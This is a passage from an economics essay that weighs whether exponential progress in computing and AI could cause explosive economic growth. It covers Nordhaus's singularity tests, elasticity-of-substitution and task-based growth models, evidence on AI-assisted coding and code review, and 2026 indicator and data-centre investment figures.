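Regulation is the explanation Andreessen now prefers, and it does slow some changes. Licensing rules limit who may treat patients, and insurers may not pay for a new kind of service. Veterinary care offers one test of how much this matters, because it has lighter regulation and much less insurance. In *Is American Pet Health Care (Also) Uniquely Inefficient?* (2017), Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Atul Gupta found that American spending on pets' health had grown rapidly, much as spending on people's health had. This suggests that regulation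 is not the full explanation, although owners may simply have bought more care for their animals.

Poor measurement hides some real progress. A hospital stay today can include treatments that were unavailable in 1980, but a price index may record only the higher bill. In *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998), the economist David Cutler and three colleagues tried to correct this for heart attacks. Once they counted the value of longer survival, the inflation-adjusted price of treatment fell by about 1% a year instead of rising. Similar errors may affect other treatments, but 1% a year is still far from the 35% in computing.

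### Exponential computing for linear gains

Cheaper computing can also make a product better. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures by how much, comparing computing power with performance in five fields. For chess and Go, performance is a player's Elo rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. For protein folding, it is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one.

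| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Yearly growth in computing used | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 51% | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 145% | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 85% | 33 |

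In each field, every tenfold increase in computing improves the result by the same amount, so computing has to grow exponentially for the result to improve at a steady rate. American forecasters, for example, cut their three-day temperature error from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. By this estimate, cutting the error by one more degree would take 1,000 times as much computing, which would take about 17 years to reach at the past rate of growth.

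Chess shows how this happens. A program looks ahead through possible moves, each of which leads to several replies. With ten options at each turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. In general, N = b^d, where N is the number of positions, b the number of options and d the depth. Solving for depth gives d = log N / log b, so if N grows exponentially, d grows linearly. Smarter programs skip many moves, which lowers b, but d still grows linearly.

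Weather models have a similar problem. Halving the size of the grid cells in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computing. Small errors in the starting measurements also grow as the forecast runs, so forecasters repeat it with slightly different starting values, which can multiply the computing needed by another 50 to 100.

The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues found computing figures for only five protein-folding systems in about 200 papers. For oil, they meant to compare four companies but kept only BP, because the others had too few data points or implausible ones. They estimate that BP's success rate with a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Increasing computing by 70% a year would have added only about 10 points a year. Neither trend can continue for long, because a success rate has to stay between 0 and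 100%.

Algorithms improved in the same years as computing, so a regression can overstate computing's effect by including gains that came from better programs. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program would have reached world-champion level on an ordinary computer from 1994. They rely on experiments within each field to show that more computing causes better results. These experiments seem convincing about the direction of the effect, but less so about its exact size.

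Whether a gain looks linear also depends on the unit. A lead of 242 Elo points, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing, means an expected score of about 80% against the weaker player. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the odds by about four, so chess programs improved exponentially when measured in odds. A steady gain can also have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold, as when a predicted protein shape becomes accurate enough to replace a laboratory experiment. A defender of step 3 could fairly say that Thompson's data are consistent with such jumps, but exponential growth in computing doesn't guarantee them.

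### Finished software

Software would be the most likely industry to improve at the pace of computing, because its product has always been data. Coding is also among the jobs that AI has changed most. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when such tools were less common.

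Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. But they worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% and releases by only 20%.

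Before new code is released, people have to review changes, combine them and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how readily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that more code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. If both inputs start with equal weight, for illustration, tripling the code alone raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

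Counting releases may miss much of the gain, because a release can contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by looking at use. The number of new apps has risen in Apple's store and among extensions for the Chrome browser, with a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where many of the benefits could be.

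One estimate of the gain for programmers in general is much smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes an analysis of over 30 million commits. In the United States, AI wrote an estimated 29% of functions in Python, a common programming language, but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues' higher figures are for people who chose to adopt the tools, including the most recent agents.

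*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the same bottleneck inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally check before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 to 44 a month. The researchers compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attributed an increase of about 46% to adopting and using AI, but they could not determine the exact effect because the tools were not assigned at random.

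The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%.

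Code quality did not visibly decline. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older projects. Much of a large company's business may depend on older code that few people understand.

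### Could AI and robots remove the remaining steps?

Defenders of step 3 can reply that all this evidence describes industries that are still only partly automated. Review limited programmers because people did it, and the company in He and colleagues' study had already automated much of it. On this view, s can change as an industry automates. AI could take over a hospital's office work and then its diagnosis, and robots could do the nursing and run the drug laboratory, until nearly all of the cost was computing.

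This is the right reply to the bottleneck argument. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 allows another tenfold fall in cost. If costs fall by 35% a year, that takes a little over five years, so to keep pace with computing, the industry would have to eliminate nine tenths of its remaining non-computing cost about every five years. Robots make this harder, because they contain motors, batteries and metal, and most physical technologies improve much more slowly than chips.

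Drug trials are also hard to speed up. Robots could run thousands of laboratory experiments at once, but to learn whether a drug prevents deaths over five years, researchers usually have to wait five years. A computer model of the body might shorten the wait if it predicted the results of real trials well. Building such a model requires good data on the diseases for which data is now worst, so the wait may shrink slowly at first even if AI improves quickly.

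If human steps were being removed, the effects would probably appear first in software. Releases and use would start to grow as fast as commits, and companies would cut human review without seeing more failures or repair work later. Review practices are moving in that direction, but most people still keep control. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand or guide their review of pull requests. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own.

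In medicine, better evidence would be a rising share of AI-designed drugs that pass late-stage trials, compared with other drugs for the same diseases, and a falling total cost per approval. For hospitals and schools, it would be a quality-adjusted price that fell by 20 or 30% a year and kept falling after the paperwork had gone digital. A single large drop, like the one in music, would fit the bottleneck arithmetic equally well, so the test has to run beyond the first few years.

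## When does fast progress in computing speed up the whole economy?

A whole economy can get around a bottleneck in ways that a single hospital cannot. People can spend more on whatever has become cheap, and firms can change how they make everything else. In Nordhaus's theory, an economic singularity depends on how readily they do so. Fast progress in computers does not necessarily affect overall growth because, as he writes, "the economy does not run on bits alone". He divides the economy into information and "stuff", meaning labour, energy, materials and other conventional goods and inputs. Growth speeds up if information readily replaces stuff, either in what people buy or in how firms produce. Otherwise, progress in computing eventually becomes irrelevant to growth.

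The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is roughly the percentage by which buyers increase their use of information, relative to stuff, when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is 1, the lower price and the larger quantity cancel out, so information's share of spending stays the same. As information gets cheaper, its share rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

### What people buy

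Suppose consumers divide their money between computers and everything else, with prices p₁ and p₂ and quantities C₁ and C₂. If σ is constant, their choices follow

C₁/C₂ = k(p₁/p₂)^(−σ)

where k is a constant that reflects their tastes. Multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ gives the ratio of spending on the two goods:

p₁C₁/(p₂C₂) = k(p₁/p₂)^(1−σ)

Productivity grows at rate h₁ in making computers and at rate h₂ in making everything else. Competition passes these gains on to buyers, so the relative price of computers falls at rate h₁ − h₂. The spending ratio therefore grows at rate (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

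Nordhaus applies this to American computer purchases. Computers' relative price fell by about 10% a year, and they made up about 2.0% of consumption in 2000. With σ at 1.25, their share grows by about 2.5% a year (0.25 × 10%), from 2.0% to 2.6% after a decade, which is almost exactly what happened. Total consumption growth rises only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year.

The table extends his example, assuming that productivity grows 11% a year in computers and 1% in everything else. It also shows the results if σ is 0.5 instead.

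| Year | Computers' share, σ = 1.25 | Total growth | Computers' share, σ = 0.5 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.20% | 2.0% | 1.20% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.26% | 1.2% | 1.12% |
| 50 | 6.6% | 1.66% | 0.17% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 2.99% | 0.01% | 1.00% |
| 200 | 75.2% | 8.52% | almost 0 | 1.00% |

With σ at 0.5, people buy more computers every year but spend a shrinking part of their income on them, and total growth falls to the pace of the rest of the economy. This is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Live music is a standard example. A concert takes as many musician-hours as it did a century ago, so it becomes expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts anyway, industries like this one, where productivity grows slowly, take a growing share of spending and lower the economy's average growth rate.

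With σ at 1.25, growth accelerates, but computers would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending. Growth also can't exceed 11% a year, because an economy that buys only computers can't grow faster than its computer industry. In his 2015 paper, Nordhaus counts this acceleration as a possible route to a singularity, but growth in this example would never reach his own 20% threshold.

To test which column is closer to reality, Nordhaus used official data on up to 89 categories of American consumption, from housing to food eaten on the farm. He regressed the change in each category's spending on the change in its relative price. By the spending formula above, the coefficient should equal 1 − σ, so a positive coefficient means σ is below 1. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 means the difference from σ = 1 is probably not chance.

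| Period | Coefficient | Implied σ | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.59 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 | −1.58 |
| All four periods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.10 |
| 1929–2012, first to last year | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.04 |

Nordhaus concludes that demand is inelastic over the whole record. This fits the last two rows, but most of the evidence for it comes from the two decades after 1948. The data since 1969 are consistent with σ = 1, and the most recent estimate is slightly above 1.

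The regression also can't fully separate the effect of prices from other influences on spending. The relative price of information equipment fell by an average of 21.1% and its share of spending rose by 4.7%, which implies a σ of about 1.2. The price of internet services fell by only 5.4% while their share rose by 24.7%, which would imply a σ above 5, but people were mostly buying something that had not existed before. Richer households may likewise spend more on health care whatever its price, which would make demand look less elastic than it is.

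In practice, the shift in spending has made little difference. Nordhaus estimates that the Baumol effect lowers consumption growth by 0.098 percentage points a year, or 0.015 points excluding petrol, for well-measured industries that make up about a third of the economy.

### How firms produce

Substitution in production can have a much stronger effect, because firms can use information equipment to make more information equipment. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, expected computers to become able to do anything a person could do, but he did not think they would greatly speed up productivity growth. Nordhaus argues that Simon wrongly assumed capital's share of national income would stay nearly constant.

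In the model that Nordhaus uses instead, output is

Y = F(AK, L)

K is the stock of information capital, such as computers and software, and A is its quality. L stands for labour and, for simplicity, all other inputs. Doubling both AK and L doubles output. If α is the percentage by which output rises when AK rises by 1%, then

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

where g means a growth rate. People save a fixed share s of output and invest it, so g(K) = sY/K if nothing wears out. In competitive markets, α equals capital's share of income. When σ is constant, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (AK/L)^((σ−1)/σ), so σ decides what happens to α as computing improves:

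- **σ below 1.** Capital's share falls towards zero as AK outgrows L. Output growth falls to the growth rate of labour, and output per person stops growing.
- **σ equal to 1.** Capital's share stays constant. On a steady path, output and capital grow at the same rate, and solving the equation gives g(Y) = g(L) + αg(A)/(1 − α). If α is 0.05, quality improves by 10% a year and labour is constant, output grows by about 0.5% a year.
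- **σ above 1.** Capital's share rises towards one. Output becomes nearly proportional to AK, so Y/K grows as fast as A. If A grows at a constant rate h, then g(Y) = h + sY/K, and sY/K itself grows exponentially.

If σ is above 1, h is 10% and sY/K has reached 10%, the economy is growing by 20% a year. From then on, sY/K doubles about every seven years, so growth rises to 30%, then 50%, then 90%. Growth accelerates because people invest part of the output from information capital in more information capital, and every new unit is better than the last.

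The growth rate in this model has no upper limit, but output stays finite at every date. Output follows the double exponential curve from the first section, not the hyperbola. As in Kurzweil's version of that curve, one of the exponentials is an assumption. The quality of capital improves at a constant rate h, and there is no explanation in the model for why it should keep doing so.

Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, σ at 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years, passing 20% a year around the time capital's share of income passes 80%. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year. Workers' share of output shrinks toward zero, but output grows so fast that their wages still rise.

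A simpler calculation shows how strongly output depends on σ. Suppose information capital starts with a 5% share of income (an assumed figure), and its effective quantity AK then rises a thousandfold or a millionfold while L stays fixed. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

| σ | AK rises 1,000-fold | AK rises 1,000,000-fold | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
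| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | none |
| 1.25 | 2.00 | 16 | none |
| 1.6 | 3.6 | 445 | none |

If σ is 0.6, no amount of computing can raise output by more than about 8%. If σ is 1.6, a millionfold increase in computing raises output 445-fold. The outcomes for different values of σ diverge much less over the first thousandfold increase than over the second, so an economy can be on the explosive path for a long time without looking very different from one headed for stagnation.

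### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists have mostly estimated σ for capital as a whole. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of models of AI and growth, describes those estimates as substantially below 1 in a variety of settings, but notes a problem with applying them to better machines. If σ is below 1, improving capital should raise labour's share of income, yet that share has fallen in recent decades, especially in the industries that automated most.

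Separating types of capital may resolve the conflict. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) used data from Korean firms and workplaces to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between equipment and labour, in line with earlier studies of individual firms, but 1.6 between software and labour. These estimates imply that software, unlike the average machine, replaces workers.

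In an earlier draft of the same paper, Aum and Shin (2022) explain the method. Korean accounting rules make firms record the software they buy, which few countries' data show separately. Wages differ between regions, while a program or a machine costs about the same everywhere, so the economists could compare how firms respond to higher wages. In a simple two-input case, a firm that pays 10% more for labour would spend about 6% more on software relative to wages if σ is 1.6. If σ is 0.6, it would spend about 4% less on equipment relative to wages. The draft's estimates were slightly different, at 0.5 for equipment and 1.7 for software, but the contrast between the two was the same.

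This is the best evidence so far for the explosive case, which in Nordhaus's model requires a σ above 1 for the kind of capital that improves fastest. But it isn't an estimate of his parameter, because his information capital includes computers, which are equipment, as well as software. Firms also need hardware and electricity to run software, however well it replaces clerks. The data cover only software that firms buy, not what they write themselves.

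Software's effect on incomes is also a poor guide to its effect on output. Aum and Shin attribute two thirds of the fall in labour's share of Korean income between 1990 and 2018 to the rise of software, half of it through direct replacement of labour and half through higher profit margins at software-intensive firms. A firm that raises its margin takes a larger share of income without producing anything more, so this second half doesn't bring the economy closer to the explosive growth Nordhaus describes.

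A larger difficulty is that the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. The Korean estimate comes from firms that all employ people and face moderately different wages. The prediction requires σ to stay above 1 while computing improves a millionfold and labour's share shrinks towards zero. Trammell and Korinek warn that σ may rise or fall as the proportions of capital and labour change, and may also change over time for other reasons.

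The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers could fall as a firm automates. In a call centre, software can answer the common questions, so when wages rise the firm quickly replaces many of its staff, and an economist measures a high elasticity. The remaining staff handle disputes that need judgement and a person with authority to settle them. More copies of the same software can't settle these disputes, so the elasticity drops. The elasticity could also rise, for example in a warehouse that gains little from robots until the owner rebuilds it without space for people.

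Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper with the same title as the Korean study, point out that firms have to redesign their work before AI becomes productive. Until they have done so, data on incomes understate how much labour AI will eventually replace. Estimates of σ are also biased because a few leading AI developers account for much of the investment and may not resemble the firms that only use AI. Even a perfect estimate of σ would not give the gain in output, which depends on whether AI takes over the tasks that limit production.

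### The tasks that remain

Models built from tasks make this last point precise. The best known is by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Producing anything requires many tasks, which are poor substitutes for one another. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and people do the rest. With equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 between them, output is

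Y = 1/[β²/K + (1 − β)²/L]

where K is the effective amount of capital and L is labour. If capital becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and output can't exceed L/(1 − β)². With half of all tasks automated, this ceiling is four times what people could produce without machines. With 90% automated it is 100 times, and with 99% it is 10,000 times. Only when β reaches 1 does the ceiling vanish.

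So automation can continue for centuries without causing explosive growth. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year, 1 − β shrinks by 1% a year and the ceiling rises by about 2%, which happens to be close to the long-run growth rate of American output per person. Growth accelerates only if firms automate a growing percentage of the remaining tasks each year, or if they automate all of them.

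Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Bontadini and colleagues use the idea to explain why a steep fall in the price of AI may bring only modest gains: AI may keep improving at tasks that were not the constraint. For example, software accounts for about 2.4% of US GDP by the official measure given earlier. If the elasticity between software and everything else is 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would multiply total output by 1/(1 − 0.024), an increase of about 2.5%.

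Machines have taken over some tasks completely. In the nineteenth century, firms paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Mechanical calculators ended the demand for this skill, and arithmetic has since become almost free. This did not cause explosive economic growth, because once arithmetic is almost free, making it even cheaper saves little money.

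*Computerizing Industries and Routinizing Jobs* (Aum, Lee and Shin, 2018) uses the same mechanism to help explain the slowdown in American productivity growth. Occupations and industries with fast productivity growth shrink relative to the rest, because their output complements what the others produce. They need fewer and fewer people for their part of the work, so their progress raises average productivity less. Until the end of the 1990s, very fast productivity growth in the computer industry, which sold to every other industry, hid this drag. The drag became visible when that growth slowed in the 2000s.

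However, the task model does not rule out explosive growth, which people who cite it against a singularity sometimes overlook. Suppose AI raises the automated fraction of tasks from 50% to 99% over 20 years. The ceiling on output then rises from 4 to 10,000, or by about 48% a year, even though people still do 1% of the tasks. Even if the tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the ceiling would rise by about 22% a year. Output would lag behind the ceiling because people would have to build the machines first. So weak links, the tasks people still do, prevent explosive growth only if they remain a sizeable part of the work or disappear slowly.

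### When machines replace labour

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) considers what would happen if the weak links disappeared. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. He finds that many standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively.

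In ordinary economic models, investment has diminishing returns. If a factory keeps adding machines but not workers, the workers soon have no time to run another machine, so each new one adds little output. With machines that need no workers, returns no longer diminish in this way. More capital produces more output, and people invest part of that output in still more capital.

Removing labour from production is not enough to produce an explosion. Trammell and Korinek show that if output is AK, where K is the capital stock and A is the constant annual output per unit of capital, output grows at the steady rate sA, where s is the share of output saved. Suppose people save 20% of output and the capital stock produces a third of its value each year. The economy then grows by 6.7% a year, before subtracting wear and tear. Reaching 30% would require capital that produces one and a half times its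 value every year, or a far higher saving rate. For growth to keep accelerating, A has to keep rising as well.

In Nordhaus's model, A rises by assumption. In Davidson's, it rises through research, with AI systems adding to the supply of ideas as growing populations did before about 1880. This feedback loop depends on how far AI can automate research. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. The economists in the survey he consulted were much more sceptical. Every one of them thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise on the question at only about 6 out of 10. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), cited by Trammell and Korinek, think explosive growth is more likely. They estimate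 a roughly 50% chance that growth rises at least tenfold if AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks arrives this century.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives a singularity without assuming that information and labour are good substitutes in the economy as a whole. Production in its model again requires many tasks, but either people or machines can do each one, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Doing a task generates data that make machines better at it. A machine's productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η (eta) is between 0 and 1, so each further gain takes more data than the last.

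With a fixed stock of capital, automation in this model slows down. Farboodi and colleagues prove that, if tasks are not too easily substituted for each other, the share of tasks done by people shrinks as a power of time. If η is 0.5, the share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so each halving takes about twice as long as the one before. People keep a long tail of tasks for which machines have little data and would cost more than workers.

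Once people can also build more capital, the result changes completely, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Farboodi and colleagues explain this with an economy in which Y = AK and people save a share s. Since A never falls, output grows at least as fast as

dY/dt = (s − δ/A)AY

where δ (delta) is the rate at which capital wears out. If A rises with output as Y^ω, for some positive ω (omega), this approaches dY/dt = sY^(1+ω). That is the feedback equation from the first section with φ above 1, and it produces a hyperbola. Data alone or capital alone gives only finite growth, but each makes the other more productive.

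This answers part of the objection from weak links. At any moment, capital and labour may be poor substitutes, with a measured σ below 1. Over time, though, machines take over more tasks, until they can do everything that people do. Estimates of σ from today's economy would not predict this. Some weak-link models also allow a singularity. According to Farboodi and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti find one if capital benefits enough from the stock of ideas.

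The proof establishes that, on its assumptions, the singularity happens at a finite date, but that date can be very distant. In a simplified version where people save a constant share, nothing wears out, and data and capital grow in proportion, ω equals η/(1 + η). If the economy is already fully automated and growing at 3% a year, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.03ω) years. That is 100 years if η is 0.5 and about 367 years if η is 0.1.

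Automation could also begin very unevenly. Farboodi and colleagues find that when data from some tasks help with others, a core of closely related tasks, such as those in software and coding, can be automated long before the rest. Strong progress in the core may even delay automation elsewhere, because investors put capital where it is already most productive. Rapid automation of programming would therefore be weak evidence that the rest of the economy would soon follow.

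In Nordhaus's simulation, wages explode along with output because machines can only ever partly replace labour. In the data-driven model, machines can fully replace people at each task, and wages eventually stagnate while output explodes.

The strongest assumption in the data-driven model is that machines get better at every task, from writing code to nursing, without limit as data accumulate. The model also assumes that production uses only labour and capital. But some tasks need a fixed amount of time, like the five-year drug trials in the previous section, and others need land, energy or ore. If any of these is essential and hard to replace, it can limit output even after labour no longer does.

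Nordhaus thinks that better technology could, at least in theory, overcome this objection. The energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, so scarce inputs do not have to limit growth if people need less and less of them. But this may not apply to goods such as houses and meals, which, unlike calculations, have a minimum size that matters to their users. An economy could escape this limit if people came to prefer goods made mostly of information, but the outcome would then depend again on the elasticity of demand, which has been close to 1 in the American data since 1969.

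## Do economic data show a singularity approaching?

An economy heading for explosive growth should show signs of it in national statistics long before growth reaches 20% a year. In 2015, Nordhaus named seven such signs and looked for them in American data. One concerns what people buy, and the other six come from his model of production, in which continually improving information capital replaces labour.

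### Seven tests

All figures in this table come from the 2015 version of his paper. Productivity here means multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fast | Over 1929–2012 it shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
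| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014 and drifted down slightly | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| The price of capital falls ever faster relative to wages | It fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock outgrows output | Capital per unit of output fell in all three periods | Negative |
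| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | Real wages grew 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that four of the six predictions about production had the wrong sign. For example, the model predicts that wage growth should speed up, but it had slowed.

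For the two positive results, Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity would be if the trends continued. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The actual share was around 40%, so if it rose by 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2100. He gave a margin of 20 years either way, depending on the years used to fit the trend. That margin looks too narrow, because the share had risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that pace it would take two centuries to reach 80%.

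The comparison also makes the singularity look too near. The model groups buildings and ordinary machines with labour, so the 80% refers only to information capital. Nordhaus, however, compared that figure with the income of all capital, including houses. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

He put the second date more than a century away, again using 80% as the threshold. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6% of private capital in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012. If the share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 80% in a little under 140 years. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points, it will take about 660 years. These dates are too sensitive to the growth assumption to count as forecasts, but on either calculation the economy of 2012 was a long way from the threshold.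 The share of information-processing equipment alone had fallen, from 4.5% of private capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

### The later versions

Nordhaus changed the list of tests in a revision dated January 2017. He dropped capital prices and wages. He also stopped counting consumer spending as a test, because a shift in what people buy cannot produce unlimited growth. He added one test of whether capital readily replaces labour and another of whether statisticians are missing productivity growth. Three results were negative, one was ambiguous, and the same two as before were positive, though he now called those two weak.

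The ambiguous result was Nordhaus's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. For American business from 1948 to 2014, he estimated 1.08 if technology favoured neither input and 0.66 if he allowed it to favour one at a steady rate. He also calculated an elasticity between information-processing equipment and other capital, which was about 1.6 over 1929–2015 but only 0.7 after 2000. The revised paper extended the productivity data back to 1890. Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and had slowed to about 1.0% a year in 2000–2014.

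The article published in 2021 uses the same six indicators as the 2017 revision. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, Nordhaus again concludes that the singularity is "not near". He calls the conclusion tentative and offers the tests as a source of early warning signs. The results above use data that end by 2015, before chatbot subscriptions were sold, so they need updating.

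### What the indicators show in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes monthly readings in *Tracking the economic singularity*, which covers twelve series. Three are kept from the six indicators of 2021: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The others include interest rates and electricity generation.

The lab left out the ratio of capital to output because it is uncertain whether the ratio would rise or fall. It may rise while firms build up their stock of machines, but once machines do nearly all the work, each unit of capital produces increasingly more, which lowers the ratio. A falling ratio, which Nordhaus counted against a singularity, could therefore also occur during one.

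To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate thousands of possible later paths on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and only ordinary fluctuations followed. If the latest one-year average is higher than 95% of the simulated values, they call it strong evidence. Between 80% and 95% counts as mild evidence, and the bottom 20% counts as contradictory. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

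| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
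| Contradictory | None |

The supply-chain measures calculate the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, both at the producer and at all its suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines make both the product and the machines used to produce it, without paid labour. One measure tracks electronics and the other whichever industry has the highest share, and neither is rising.

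The two strong ratings are less dramatic than they sound, because a series can earn one by continuing an old trend. Suppose capital's share stood at 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since, reaching nearly 45% by 2026. If ordinary fluctuations rarely exceed two points, the share earns a strong rating even though AI has not changed its path. The researchers chose this rule deliberately because they count a persistent trend as evidence, and they note that both strongly rated series are continuing their historical rise.

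The number of positive ratings is also hard to interpret. If all twelve indicators were flat, about 2.4 would still land in the mild or strong categories by chance. Six did, but three of those measure software or information equipment, so they tend to rise together and are not independent evidence.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. In an earlier version of its tracker, it also warned that the signals are "not necessarily proof of impending explosive economic growth". That version rated interest rates neutral, while the current one gives them a mild rating with the same written assessment, so a series near a boundary can change category without much happening in the economy.

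Output and productivity matter most for an economic singularity, and other data series matter mainly as signs of where those two are heading. The output and productivity data are neutral on whether a singularity is approaching. The signs in favor come from data on the assets firms own, the distribution of income, and borrowing costs.

### The AI building boom

Some of these readings are likely to rise further whatever AI does for productivity, because technology companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

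| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate because the companies report worldwide spending, which includes some warehouses and offices. Even so, the 2026 forecast is well above the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

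A boom in data-centre construction affects the indicators whether or not AI has made anyone more productive. Servers count as information equipment as soon as a company installs them, so they raise information capital's share of all capital even if they stand idle. Data centres use electricity, and companies that borrow to build them push up interest rates. Construction also adds to output directly. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output over the year to the last quarter of 2025.

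The tracker's July readings for information capital probably miss much of the boom's spending in 2025 and 2026, because BEA publishes detailed capital stock figures only once a year. These indicators may therefore look more like a singularity in the next release because of spending that people already know about.

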